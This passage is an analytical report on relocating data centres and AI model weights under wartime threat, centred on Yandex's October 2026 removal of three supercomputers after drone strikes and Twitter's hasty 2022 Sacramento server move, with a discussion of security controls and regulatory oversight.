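# Relocating data centres and AI model weights under threat, and what it does to security and oversight

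## What has to move, and what depends on staying in place

A data centre is a building full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Banks, shops, ministries and armies run much of their software there, often on machines rented from a few large cloud providers. AI companies use the biggest data centres to train and run their models. Relocation means moving hardware, data or AI models to another site because an attack has damaged the first site or threatens to. Operators have long planned for fires, floods and power cuts, but planning for enemy attack is newer. It has to account for the interest that governments and other outsiders have in where some of the contents go, because they are so valuable or dangerous, which ordinary disaster planning can mostly ignore.

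Moving data centres out of danger became a practical question in 2026. Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud data centres in the Gulf in March, a Russian strike destroyed a commercial data centre in Kyiv in September, and Ukrainian drones hit three sites of the Russian internet company Yandex in October. Yandex said that same month that it had moved its three AI supercomputers to new sites. Spies and hackers had targeted data centres before, as an article from Georgia Tech points out, but the Gulf strikes were physical attacks on buildings. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security firm Infoblox, told Scientific American that 2026 would be the first year in which destroying data centres by drone became commonplace.

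In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026), Connor Martin, a national security fellow at an American think tank, wrote that data centres "cannot pick up and move when threatened", unlike the American bombers that had left Britain earlier that month. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, makes nearly the same claim but adds that data can move fairly easily. The cases from 2026, and some older ones from other fields, test Martin's claim. It is trivially true of buildings, but Yandex was talking about the machines inside, and an AI developer may care most about a single set of files, so it helps to consider the parts of a data centre separately.

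### What an AI data centre consists of

The computing happens in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. An AI rack holds graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once, along with ordinary processors and networking gear. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in a non-AI data centre commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

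Cables and switches join the racks into a cluster, a set of AI chips connected closely enough to train or run one model. During training, each chip does part of the calculation and constantly exchanges results with the others. If some racks are removed, a company that only runs finished models can continue to serve a smaller number of users, but a training run that spans the whole cluster has to stop, at least while engineers rearrange it. Training therefore stops long before all the racks have been moved out.

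Storage systems hold the training data and the models. The electrical equipment includes large transformers, switchgear and in some cases a new substation, according to the Institute for Progress' *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024). Diesel generators supply power during interruptions. Epoch AI notes that plans for one site Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic include 238 of them.

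Relocation also depends heavily on cooling. The Institute for Progress estimates that air can cool a rack drawing 20 to 30 kilowatts, or perhaps 50 with additional heat exchangers. Above that, operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips, transfer the heat to a water circuit, and expel it outdoors through chillers and sometimes cooling towers. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, and that older data centres cannot run such equipment without being rebuilt.

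Racks, switches and disks can be moved, as can a generator with the help of a crane. The substation, pipework and grid connection stay behind, so an operator moving modern AI racks needs a hall that already has equivalents. Building one from scratch is slow. Epoch AI gives a construction time of about two years for the OpenAI data centre at Abilene, Texas, a $32 billion project with a few thousand construction workers. It mentions one exception, xAI's first Colossus cluster, which the company reportedly built in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years. Getting electricity can take longer than constructing the building. In 2024, the Institute for Progress quoted an energy consultant who put the wait for power at "three years to none".

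Staff are in a sense the most mobile part, but they also carry knowledge that nobody has written down. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes the techniques and design know-how behind AI systems as scattered across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. Practical knowledge, such as how a particular cluster's cabling differs from the plan, is presumably scattered in the same way. The restart will take longer if the machines move without the people who know them.

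### Why weights can be copied and chips cannot

Model weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how a model treats its input. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes them as capturing what the model has learned. Whoever holds the weights and enough chips can run the model. In its 2024 work on securing weights, RAND called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation because a thief who has them can use the model with almost no restraint.

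Model weights are a large set of files, so a developer can send a copy to another country while the original keeps running. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, describes frontier weights as terabytes in size, far too big to memorise or pass on in conversation and awkward to smuggle out unnoticed, but easy to use once stolen. A GPU has to be physically moved, which takes it out of service at the old site before it can start at the new one, and if a drone destroys it, the owner has to buy another. This is a serious matter for Yandex, because its supercomputers use American-designed chips that, in Martin's judgement, Russia cannot easily replace.

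Copying weights leaves the original behind, so a company that sends its weights abroad ahead of an attack has two sets to guard. It may have more copies than it realises, because some developers still keep weights on researchers' own laptops, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run, with the weights and the extra data needed to resume it. Developers save checkpoints regularly so that they lose hours of work rather than months if hardware fails. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that a checkpoint is both the means of recovering a long run and a portable copy of the model. A thief could therefore steal the model by copying the same checkpoint that an operator under attack would move to safety.

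### Why data centres make attractive targets

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College describe data centres as large, fixed and costly sites that depend on local power, water and data lines, each of which an enemy can also attack. A hit on one harms its operator and everyone who relies on it. Damage to the cooling or power distribution can disable a facility even if its servers are intact, according to Mint's account of Martin's analysis.

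Data centres are hard to hide. Their chillers sit outdoors in long rows to release heat, and Epoch AI says satellite images are enough to identify them. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says generators and turbines are exposed too. Moving a large cluster puts distance between it and the enemy and gains some time, but it will need similar cooling at its new site, and a patient adversary can look for it there. A small cluster moved into an existing data centre might be harder to find.

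*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that one motive for the strikes is to hurt Gulf states that have invested heavily in attracting American technology companies. There is also a military motive, because armed forces increasingly depend on commercial cloud services for both ordinary data and the computing behind AI, according to *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Iranian state media justified the strike in Bahrain by claiming that the site supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Outsiders can rarely check such a claim. The RUSI paper suggests that even armies cannot reliably tell how far an enemy is using a given cloud site, which leaves a purely civilian operator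 with no good way to prove that its site has no military use.

### What an operator can do under threat

**Failover** shifts work to machines already running elsewhere, without moving any hardware. Cloud providers design for it. *Global infrastructure*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines a region as a physical location with several availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power and networking. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, a region's zones are up to about 100 kilometres apart. That is close enough for a system to write the same data to two zones almost at once, and far enough that one fire, flood or power cut should not stop both.

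Those are accidents, though, and an attacker can target two zones on the same night. Work then has to move to another region, but AWS copies customers' resources between regions only if they arrange it. Madory told Stokel-Walker that many don't because of the expense and complexity. Spare chips in the other region are scarce, but distance is a small obstacle for language models. According to Epoch AI, a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to go from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around 10 seconds to write a thousand-word answer.

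**Copying data or weights out** saves the information but leaves the machines at risk. It costs less than the alternatives and can work even after a strike, if the storage and a data line survive. Output resumes only once the copy reaches a site with enough chips to use it. The law may also restrict copying. Mint mentions Russia's strict data-localisation rules, which limit the backups companies there can keep abroad.

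**Moving the hardware** means shutting the cluster down, disconnecting it, packing and transporting it, then wiring and testing it again. The cluster produces nothing until it restarts. Martin's comparison with bombers helps show what a fast move requires. A bomber can leave at short notice because another airfield already exists, with a runway and fuel. An AI cluster would need an empty hall with unused power and the right cooling, and few operators will want to pay for one that stands idle. Those who do have such a hall might be able to move much faster than Martin suggests.

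**Dispersal** spreads capacity over several sites in advance, so that no single strike removes most of it. This makes failover possible but requires extra capacity. Oleksandr Olshansky, whose hosting company MiroHost owned the Kyiv site, told Stokel-Walker that the company had in effect doubled its computing capacity to prepare for an attack. Dispersal suits running models better than training them. Epoch AI notes that training across several data centres adds points where the network can fail, although it also lets a company use spare electricity in more places. Its best guess was that developers would continue training at single sites for about two more years.

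An operator can also stay put and harden the site. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, suggested to Stokel-Walker that operators could put screens around generators and ventilation units, and use nets or covers against aerial reconnaissance. Radar, cameras and radio sensors can warn of a drone. Stopping it is harder, because aviation law generally forbids companies to jam drones or shoot them down without permission, and some newer drones send no radio signal to jam. Olshansky doubts that any of this helps against a direct hit. Real protection would mean building deep underground, which he considers unrealistic.

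Destroying what cannot be saved is a last resort that makes sense when the danger is capture. Vogt and Kollars raise the possibility that, in a war over Taiwan, China could aim to seize, and perhaps preserve, AI data centres in the south of the island. A defender could wreck the chips and either erase the weights or discard the only key to an encrypted copy. This would keep the model and the machines from the enemy, but it would not help the users, and if there were no copy elsewhere, it would make the loss of the model certain. Someone would also need the authority to give the order while there was still time.

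### Security controls and oversight arrangements

Security controls are the physical, network and staff measures that prevent unauthorised access to weights and hardware and keep running models contained. Some are built into the site, such as the restricted physical access and data diodes (devices that let information pass in one direction only) in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for sites that run finished models. An operator that moves out has to install and test these controls again. Encryption stays on the file when it is moved, and protects stored weights on a lorry as well as it did in the data hall, provided that the keys travel separately. The destination must still be secure, because the machines there ordinarily have to decrypt the weights to run the model.

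Judging whether a destination is secure enough is difficult. Grunewald and Gershovich found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres. Martin told Stokel-Walker that the general standards focus on keeping intruders out and have little to do with drones or missiles.

Oversight arrangements allow regulators, licensing states, evaluators or inspectors outside the operator to know what is run and where. An American Validated End User authorisation, which lets an approved foreign buyer receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment, covers named sites, so chips that leave one in a hurry may end up at an address the US government has not approved. A duty to report security incidents still applies after a move, because it falls on the company wherever its machines are. But Grunewald and Gershovich found that most AI companies had no such duty. They cite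 OpenAI, which chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023.

A move can weaken oversight without weakening security, or the reverse. A company could move its racks to a better-guarded bunker without telling anyone, which would improve security but leave the licensing state with a false record. It could also report every step to its regulators but leave the disks in an unlocked lorry overnight.

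## Yandex's three supercomputers, October 2026

Yandex is the closest case to an AI developer moving its machines out of danger. The company runs Russia's main search engine and taxi, delivery, payment and cloud businesses, and trains its own language models. In October 2026 drones hit the two sites that housed its three supercomputers, and on 26 October Yandex said the machines were undamaged and had already been moved out. Almost everything else known about the move also comes from Yandex.

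### Three strikes in four days

The first drones reached Sasovo, a town south-east of Moscow, early on 8 October. Power to Yandex's cloud availability zone there began to fail at 1:31 a.m. Moscow time, according to UA.News' *Satellite images have captured damage to Yandex's data center in Russia*. Yandex shut the data centre down and asked cloud customers to shift their traffic to its other zones, which were working normally. According to Life.ru's *«Яндекс» перевёз три суперкомпьютера на новые площадки после атак на дата-центры*, drones disabled several modules of a site at Kaluga on 9 October. On 11 October they hit a site at Vladimir, which Yandex also shut down completely.

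Failover kept Yandex's main services mostly running after the first strike. After the third, people in Russia and several neighbouring countries had trouble ordering taxis and making payments, and outside companies that rented Yandex's cloud also had outages. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* cites a person familiar with the company's systems, who told the Russian news outlet The Bell that Yandex can lose one data centre without critical consequences, but that losing two causes serious problems and losing three puts the core services in doubt. Yandex had dispersed its capacity across five data centres in Russia, by that article's count, but three strikes in one week still exhausted its spare capacity.

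Airbus satellite images taken on 12 October show signs of fire across about a third of the Sasovo building, with holes in a blackened roof at its western end, according to OBOZ.UA's *Пробитий дах і сліди пожежі* (2026). At Vladimir, satellite images circulated by a Radio Free Europe journalist show damage to at least half of the buildings, according to UNN's *Photos have emerged showing the aftermath of the strike* (2026). Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin* reports damage to five of the nine buildings there.

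### The machines

Yandex named its three supercomputers Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin, after scientists. The largest, Chervonenkis, has 199 nodes (servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each) and 1,592 chips in total, according to Yandex's page *Supercomputers*. It draws 583 kilowatts, and its nodes are connected by InfiniBand, a fast networking system common in supercomputers, according to ICT.Moscow's *Chervonenkis*. The table's figures for Lyapunov come from ICT.Moscow's *Lyapunov* (2021), and those for Galushkin come from Centrum.cz. The towns and starting dates come from Vedomosti's *Россия поднялась на девятую строчку в мировом рейтинге суперкомпьютеров* (2021).

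| Machine | Site before the strikes | Started | Nodes | A100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Sasovo | June 2021 | 199 | 1,592 | 583 kW |
| Lyapunov | Sasovo | December 2020 | 137 | 1,096 | 323 kW |
| Galushkin | Vladimir | June 2021 | 136 | 1,088 | about 400 kW (estimated from Chervonenkis's draw per node) |

That makes 472 servers and 3,776 chips, together drawing perhaps 1.3 megawatts. In November 2021 all three were among the 40 fastest machines on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. By June 2026 they had fallen to 101st, 134th and 161st, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). They are small by current AI standards. Chervonenkis draws about as much power as five or six of the modern Nvidia racks described earlier, and a frontier cluster has a great many of those.

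They are also unusually easy to rehouse. Yandex's staff designed the nodes of Chervonenkis and Galushkin themselves. The company said in 2021 that the type of server it used in its supercomputers could run at 40°C without active cooling, according to Rusbase's *«Яндекс» выпустил первую партию изготовленных в России серверов* (2021). Such a server needs a hall with power and good outside airflow, but no liquid cooling. CNews reports that a source told Forbes the three machines are independent units that can sit in different places. Yandex therefore had to find three rooms with a few hundred kilowatts each, which a large internet company, or a landlord it rents from, might well have free.

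Yandex had good reason to relocate its hardware. American export controls cover the A100 and systems containing it, so, as Centrum.cz points out, the company could not quickly and legally buy an identical cluster at any price. An American firm in the same position might instead claim on its insurance and order newer chips.

### Removed, but not reported working

Yandex's press office said on 26 October that the three machines had left their former sites and that the company was setting them up at new ones, according to M24.ru's *"Яндекс" перенесет свои суперкомпьютеры на новые площадки*. The business daily Kommersant, in *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы* (2026), reported that they would start work soon. Yandex gave no date for either the removal or the start of work.

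The dates of the strikes and the statement set an upper limit on how long the removal took. M24.ru published the news at three in the afternoon on 26 October, about eighteen and a half days after the power began to fail at Sasovo, so Chervonenkis and Lyapunov must have been removed within that time. For Galushkin, at Vladimir, the limit is about fifteen and a half days. These periods include fighting the fires, inspecting the buildings and deciding what to do, so the dismantling and transport may have taken only a few days.

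The calculation assumes that Yandex started after the strikes. It might have begun to pack up Galushkin on 8 October, when Sasovo burned, in which case that machine also had up to eighteen and a half days. Yandex may have begun preparing even earlier. Russian media reported as early as 2023 that some companies were considering moving data from the Moscow area to sites east of the Urals, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (2026). If Yandex had already surveyed the new halls and planned the cabling, the eighteen days were only the last part of a longer project.

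Yandex does not appear to have announced a restart of any of the three supercomputers by early December. It held a long public broadcast about the recovery on 2 December, 55 days after the first strike. Vedomosti's account of the broadcast, *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026), covers file storage, the cloud, payments and taxis, but does not mention the supercomputers. Yandex had by then told RIA Novosti that all its services were working again, but the services can run without the supercomputers. According to CNews, a Yandex executive told Forbes in September that the company had an automatic system for lending servers to model training at night, when few users are awake. Yandex evidently has other hardware on which to train at least some models.

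Little can be concluded from the silence, because two months without a restart is consistent with both an ordinary, rather slow reinstallation and serious damage. Nebius, a Dutch company founded by former Yandex staff, seems to have needed about six months to build a comparable supercomputer, according to CNews' *Выходцы из «Яндекса» создали сверхмощный суперкомпьютер* (2023). The article also cites an unnamed manager who told Forbes that the Russian bank Sberbank had built one in three or four months. Reinstalling a machine should be faster than building one, since the owner already has the parts and knows that they once worked together. But engineers still have to recable several hundred servers and find the ones that no longer start.

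Martin's claim that data centres cannot pick up and move therefore still partly holds. If Yandex is telling the truth, a company can get a small AI cluster out of a bombed building in under three weeks, but nobody has shown that it can get the cluster running again in that time.

### Was the hardware damaged?

T-invariant, a Russian-language science outlet, gave a very different account. Its first report, which UA.News summarised, was cautious, saying that the strikes may have knocked out all three supercomputers. It based this on the drone hits to the buildings that housed the machines and on Yandex's silence about their condition. Unnamed specialists added that restoring such systems would be very hard because chips and other parts were scarce.

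By 15 October T-invariant had gone further, reporting that soot had disabled the machines, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026). Yandex's data centres cool their servers with outside air. In this account, the air carried soot and other products of the fire into the racks, causing widespread short circuits. Cleaning the servers might take up to six months, and replacing the ruined A100 chips would take years.

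Yandex does cool with outside air and was adding liquid cooling for its newer AI equipment, as CNews reported in *«Яндекс» модернизировал дата-центры для быстрого внедрения ИИ* (2026). Smoke from a roof fire could therefore be drawn into the building, and some burning materials leave residues that conduct electricity or corrode metal. But a plausible mechanism doesn't establish that all three machines failed. UA.News' summary cites no witness from inside the buildings, no document and no photograph of a server, and it doesn't explain how much smoke got in. If the fans lost power early in the fire, they would have stopped drawing air through the racks, and a server that is off when the soot settles can often be cleaned before it is restarted.

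Yandex has offered no evidence beyond a short statement. The reports in Kommersant, CNews, M24.ru and Life.ru all rely on that statement, so they don't independently confirm it. The company also had reasons to give good news. Its shares fell 3.4% after the first fire, and a decree in force since August allowed the state to take over companies that were slow to repair important facilities.

Yandex has admitted other losses, which lends its account modest support. In November it told cloud customers that some of their data had been permanently lost because of critical damage to equipment. But customers would have noticed the missing data anyway, whereas hardly anyone outside the company would notice a broken training cluster.

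The satellite images don't show which of the two accounts is right. OBOZ.UA gives the Sasovo site an installed capacity of 12 megawatts. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov together draw 0.9 megawatts, less than 8% of that, and may have occupied a similarly small part of the building. They could easily have been in the two thirds that did not burn. Galushkin looks more likely to have been damaged, because more than half of the Vladimir buildings were hit, and Centrum.cz wrote as though the drones had destroyed it. But the article relies on pictures of roofs and an estimate by a former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business that the company had lost at least half its computing power. Smoke also spreads well beyond a fire, so servers under an intact roof may still be contaminated.

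The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If a rack was coated in soot and needed a month in a workshop, a company could honestly call it undamaged and a journalist could call it disabled. Removing the machines is consistent with both accounts, because a building with holes in the roof is a poor place to clean electronics. On this evidence, much of the hardware probably survived, and some of it probably needed cleaning or repair. There is little evidence for T-invariant's strongest claim, that Yandex will need years to replace the chips.

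It is hard to see how an outsider could check this. Centrum.cz reports that Cloudflare, an American company that carries a large share of web traffic, recorded a marked drop in traffic from Yandex's networks after the strikes. That is good independent evidence about Yandex's public services, but a training cluster is used inside the company and need not send anything to the public internet. A place in the Top500 ranking of supercomputers would prove little, since CNews still lists the machines at the speeds Yandex reported in 2021. A new benchmark run would help if someone outside Yandex could watch it. A new language model from Yandex would show that the company had chips somewhere, but not that they were the chips in these three supercomputers.

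### Getting the cloud back

The recovery of Yandex's cloud business is much better documented, because customers could see whether it worked. Konstantin Kramlikh, head of infrastructure development at Yandex Cloud, said in the December broadcast that the company had opened a new zone in 13 days to give customers access to their data, and that this usually takes months. Key services were back on 23 October, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026).

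The contracts took longer to return to normal. Yandex treated 8 October to 18 November as a period of force majeure, the legal term for events that excuse a company from its obligations, and applied its service guarantees in full again from 19 November. It had made the cloud free for all of October but charged as usual from 1 November, so for 18 days customers paid the normal price without the full guarantees. UA.News reported that during the crisis Yandex had also added drone attacks to its user agreement as a ground for avoiding liability. The company called this a clarification of terms that many of its services already had.

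By 10 November, Yandex had recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. The other 2.84% could not be recovered because the equipment holding it was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform, as Prime reported in *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ более чем к 97% данных в Yandex Cloud* (2026). Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data. Customers previously had to switch those tools on, but Yandex has since made them the default for new virtual machines.

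Yandex Disk, the company's consumer file storage service, did better because it had kept copies of files at different sites and could deliver a file as long as one copy was accessible. Restoring full access still took several weeks because engineers had to reassemble racks of drives and then rebuild damaged files from fragments. Alexander Zinchenko, the technical head of the division that runs Disk, said that access had been restored for 99.99% of the data and that, as of 30 November, Yandex had not confirmed any case where every copy of a file was lost.

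Thirteen days is fast, but it is poor evidence about moving an AI cluster. Ordinary cloud work can restart on whatever servers are free, a few customers at a time. In Vedomosti's account, Kramlikh did not explain where the new zone's servers came from. They may have been spare machines already in another building or new ones awaiting installation. In either case, Yandex would have been adding capacity rather than relocating it. The episode does support keeping copies elsewhere beforehand, because the customers who lost data were the ones who had relied on a single site.

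### Keeping the new sites secret

Yandex has said that the supercomputers are going to different sites, but has not disclosed where. In 2021, by contrast, it told Vedomosti which town housed each machine. Before the strikes it was also advertising a new availability zone for 2026. Yandex Cloud told customers in its *Infrastructure updates* that the zone would have a capacity of more than 40 megawatts and stand near the company's existing data centre in the Vladimir region. It presented the closeness as an advantage, because data would take less than a millisecond to pass between the two, but the closeness would also give an enemy two targets in one area.

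Secrecy might work well for machines this small, since a few hundred kilowatts of air-cooled servers add little to what shows up in satellite images. Distance alone no longer gives much safety in Russia. On the night of the Sasovo strike, drones also attacked Bashkortostan, a region beside the Urals. Drones then hit a Sberbank data centre at Balakovo, on the Volga, on 14 October and one belonging to the internet company VK near St Petersburg on 18 October. An enemy with that reach can hit most of the data centres it knows about, so keeping a site's location secret helps protect it.

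The secret may not last, because drivers, electricians, guards and grid company staff all have some idea of what has arrived, and Yandex will keep hiring people to look after it.

Secrecy also leaves customers worse informed. Yandex says it is spreading its cloud over new independent locations in several regions. A customer choosing two zones to protect against a strike would want to know how far apart they are, whether they depend on the same substation, and what else nearby might attract drones. Under the old policy, the customer could work some of this out. Now it has to trust Yandex that the locations are independent, a few weeks after losing service because three sites failed in four days. If Yandex is renting space for the supercomputers, the other tenants may not know that they now share a building with a potential target. A company could limit the problem by telling large customers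 the distances and shared utilities in confidence, though each additional person told increases the risk of a leak.

Outside observers can no longer check what Yandex says. Researchers who estimate Russia's AI computing capacity could previously match the three machines to known buildings, but now they have only the company's statement that 3,776 chips still exist at unnamed addresses. The case is less informative about formal oversight, because no foreign licensing state or inspector is known to have been tracking these machines.

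### The state's power to take over

The Russian state can influence where such equipment goes and who runs it through Decree No. 604 on the security of critical infrastructure, which President Putin signed on 24 August 2026, six weeks before the strikes. The decree allows the government, on the president's instruction, to place a company's property under temporary management. Mossovetinfo.ru's *Указ о мерах по обеспечению безопасности объектов критической инфраструктуры* (2026) quotes the grounds, which include breaking security rules, taking security measures late or not at all, and restoring a facility late or not at all. They also include endangering a facility's normal operation, which covers ineffective defences against drones.

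The state property agency becomes the manager unless the government names someone else. The manager has all of an owner's powers except the power to dispose of the property, and the decree sets no time limit, according to The Insider's *Путин разрешил передавать государству активы компаний* (2026). The list of facilities covers communications, energy, transport and industry, and can include anything else the authorities consider especially important. According to The Record, the new rules were already affecting data centres in September, especially those that host systems for government agencies, banks and large service providers.

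First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said the government did not intend to use the power widely. A source told Kommersant that the real targets were independent oil refiners and some private regional companies (*На объектах критической инфраструктуры может быть введено временное госуправление*, 2026). Experts and companies complained that the grounds were unclear, as was the line between an owner's duty to protect a site and the Defence Ministry's. The complaint is fair for data centre owners, who may lose control of their businesses for failing to stop drones they cannot shoot down. None of the accounts of Yandex's recovery mentions the state using the decree against it.

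Still, the decree gives an operator a reason to move vulnerable equipment early and to describe any recovery as quick and complete. It covers movable property anywhere in Russia, so moving equipment within the country does not put it out of reach. The passage on property does not mention data or AI models, but disks are movable property. A manager with an owner's powers over the disks and the staff could presumably access the weights stored on them, so a threat to a building could lead to a change in who controls a model.

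A second decree, signed on 2 November, affects where displaced machines can go. Vedomosti reports that it requires every commercial data centre operator to reserve 10% of its capacity for an official list of services that have to stay available during internet shutdowns and attacks on data centres. A company with services on the list would find it easier to get emergency space, and other companies would have less to choose from.

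### Disks and weights in transit

Yandex has not said publicly how it protected the contents of the machines during the move. It may have kept a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held the machines at each moment and whether anyone could have opened them or copied their contents, but nobody outside the company can tell.

The main risk to confidentiality comes from the disks, not the chips. A GPU's working memory loses its contents, including any model weights, when the power goes off. Weights, checkpoints and training data remain on disks, which may be inside the nodes or in separate storage racks. Yandex has not said whether the disks travelled with the supercomputers or separately, or whether it encrypted or erased them first. It may have left the old storage behind and copied the models from another site. That would have been the safest course, provided that the other site had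 up-to-date copies and someone dealt properly with the disks left in the damaged buildings.

The machines were exposed before the journey as well as during it. A fire and a power cut can disable electronic locks and cameras, and they bring firefighters, investigators and repair crews into rooms that few people normally enter. The two machines at Sasovo may have stood in those conditions for up to two and a half weeks. The three supercomputers are going to different sites, so Yandex then had at least three loads to guard. If T-invariant is right about the soot, some of the servers will also have passed through cleaning workshops, where more people could handle them. The chips themselves are worth stealing because Russia cannot legally import them.

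It isn't known which models the machines held in October. Yandex used the machines for YandexGPT, its family of language models, and for search, advertising and translation. According to Centrum.cz, more than 500 employees ran over 200,000 jobs a month on them, so the storage probably held many experiments as well as the finished models. Yandex would find it hard to inventory all of that in a hurry, and without an inventory it could not be sure afterwards that nothing was missing.

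## How fast servers can be moved: Twitter's Sacramento site and the scale of a frontier cluster

Yandex took under three weeks to remove three small clusters, but it has said almost nothing about how it did so. Twitter's earlier rush to leave its data centre in Sacramento, California, at the end of 2022 is much better documented. Walter Isaacson described it in his biography of Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter that October, and American officials later questioned former staff about it. Musk wanted to stop paying about $100 million a year for the site, which was not under threat, and he was in enough of a hurry to ignore most of the usual precautions. The episode therefore gives a fair idea of how fast people can get racks out of a building when speed is almost their only concern.

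### Seven hundred racks in three days

At a meeting on 22 December, a Twitter infrastructure manager told Musk that the company could not leave safely in less than six to nine months, according to the passages of Isaacson's book in Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story Of The Day Elon Musk Decided To Personally*. Sacramento was still handling users' traffic. The servers were to go to Portland, Oregon, where the rooms had different rack and power densities and needed upgrading first. Musk gave her 90 days and said he would otherwise accept her resignation. His own estimate was two weeks, one to move the computers and one to connect them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Moving?*

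The next night, on a flight to Texas, Musk's cousin James suggested that they move the servers themselves, and Musk had the plane diverted to Sacramento. The vault held about 5,200 racks, each eight feet tall and weighing about 2,500 pounds (1.1 tonnes). An employee said that contractors would have to lift the floor panels and disconnect the cables underneath. Musk prised up a panel with a borrowed pocket knife, crawled under the floor and pulled the plugs himself.

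On Christmas Eve Musk and his helpers began wheeling racks onto a lorry without crates or padding. They had loaded four by mid-afternoon, when executives at NTT, which owned and ran the building, ordered them to stop. One warned that some floors could bear only 500 pounds and that a 2,000-pound rack would damage them. Musk replied that the racks had four wheels, so each wheel carried only 500 pounds, though the figure would be 625 at the rack weight of 2,500 pounds that Isaacson gives.

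NTT wanted Twitter to use specialist movers at $200 an hour. James Musk found a firm online that charged a tenth of that. The team then moved more than 700 racks in three days, using every available lorry in Sacramento, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk spent Christmas Eve moving servers* (2023). Twitter's infrastructure staff moved the remaining racks in January.

That is about 230 racks a day, a pace that would have emptied the site in a little over three weeks. The company, by then renamed X, later put the site's total at 5,200 racks and 148,000 servers, according to Data Center Dynamics. That is 28 servers a rack, close to the 30 in Isaacson's account. (Futurism's *Elon Musk Frantically Moved Twitter Servers Himself, Eventually Realized His Mistake* gives 700 servers instead of Isaacson's 700 racks, which would make the move nearly thirty times smaller.) Musk was right that the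 racks could leave quickly, but the manager had a better case when she said that Twitter could not leave *safely*.

### Padlocks and trackers

The servers held users' data, and Twitter was supposed to wipe them before moving them. James Musk learned this only after the team had unplugged many of them and rolled them out of the building, and the wiping software wasn't working. Elon Musk suggested locking the lorries and tracking them. Someone bought large padlocks from a hardware shop, and the team sent the combinations to Portland in a spreadsheet. For tracking, they used Apple AirTags, a consumer product for finding items such as keys.

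The building had been well guarded until then, with a retinal scan at each vault entrance. Two of the hired movers had no identification. James Musk offered the crew a dollar for every extra server they moved, which rewarded only speed.

He later told Isaacson that all the servers had reached Portland safely, and nobody has shown otherwise. But a padlock and a tracker can only show that a lorry reached the right place with its doors shut, not whether someone removed or copied a disk between the vault and the lorry, so Twitter had no real chain of custody. Encrypting the disks beforehand would have removed most of the risk without slowing the move on the day.

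Twitter was also under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, at the time. In 2022 the company had agreed with the FTC to run a privacy and security programme with independent assessments. In September 2023 government lawyers told a court that former staff had described Musk's personal involvement in a "hasty transport of unencrypted company servers", contrary to the company's security policies. The lawyers redacted the description of what the servers held, according to Techdirt's *DOJ To Court*.

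By the time of the move, so many people had left that about half of the programme's security controls had no designated owner, according to testimony that Chris Morris quotes in *Another Elon Musk book dropped on Tuesday* (2023). The accounting firm EY, Twitter's independent assessor, quit in February 2023 without producing a report. X hired another assessor and complained that the FTC's investigation was biased and out of control. In June 2026 it was trying again to get out of the order, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk tries again to escape FTC audits of X data handling* (2026).

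The FTC later established some of what had happened by using its powers to demand documents and question witnesses. Those powers probably could not have stopped the removal, because the team began it the day after James Musk suggested it on a plane.

### Seventy thousand references to Sacramento

Twitter was unstable for the next two months, according to Isaacson. In March 2023 Musk told Isaacson that the whole shutdown had been "a mistake". He had understood that the company's data centres could cover for one another, but nobody had told him that its software contained 70,000 hard-coded references to Sacramento, where programmers had named that site instead of letting the software look up an available one. Some things were still broken when he spoke.

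Musk's understanding had some basis. Extreme heat knocked out the Sacramento site on 5 September 2022, and Twitter kept running on its data centres in Portland and Atlanta, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter's data center knocked out by extreme heat in California* (2022). An executive warned then that losing another site would cut off some users. Musk made that risk permanent by removing Sacramento for good. Software that survives a short outage may also contain many jobs that fail only when the missing machines never come back.

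The move does not explain all of Twitter's outages. Data Center Dynamics lists outages in February and March 2023, but also in July, September and November 2022, before the move began. Isaacson links the move to the failure in May 2023 of Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign launch on Twitter Spaces, the company's live audio service. Former employees told Fortune (2023) that Spaces had always been buggy, that it ran on older infrastructure from another product, and that a team used to stand by to repair it during big events. Most of Twitter's staff had left by the time of the launch, which seems to explain the failure at least as well as the move does. The hard-coded references are more convincing evidence that the move caused problems, because Musk disclosed them himself even though he had every reason to defend his decision.

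X does still claim to save $100 million a year by having left.

### A planned move across Russia

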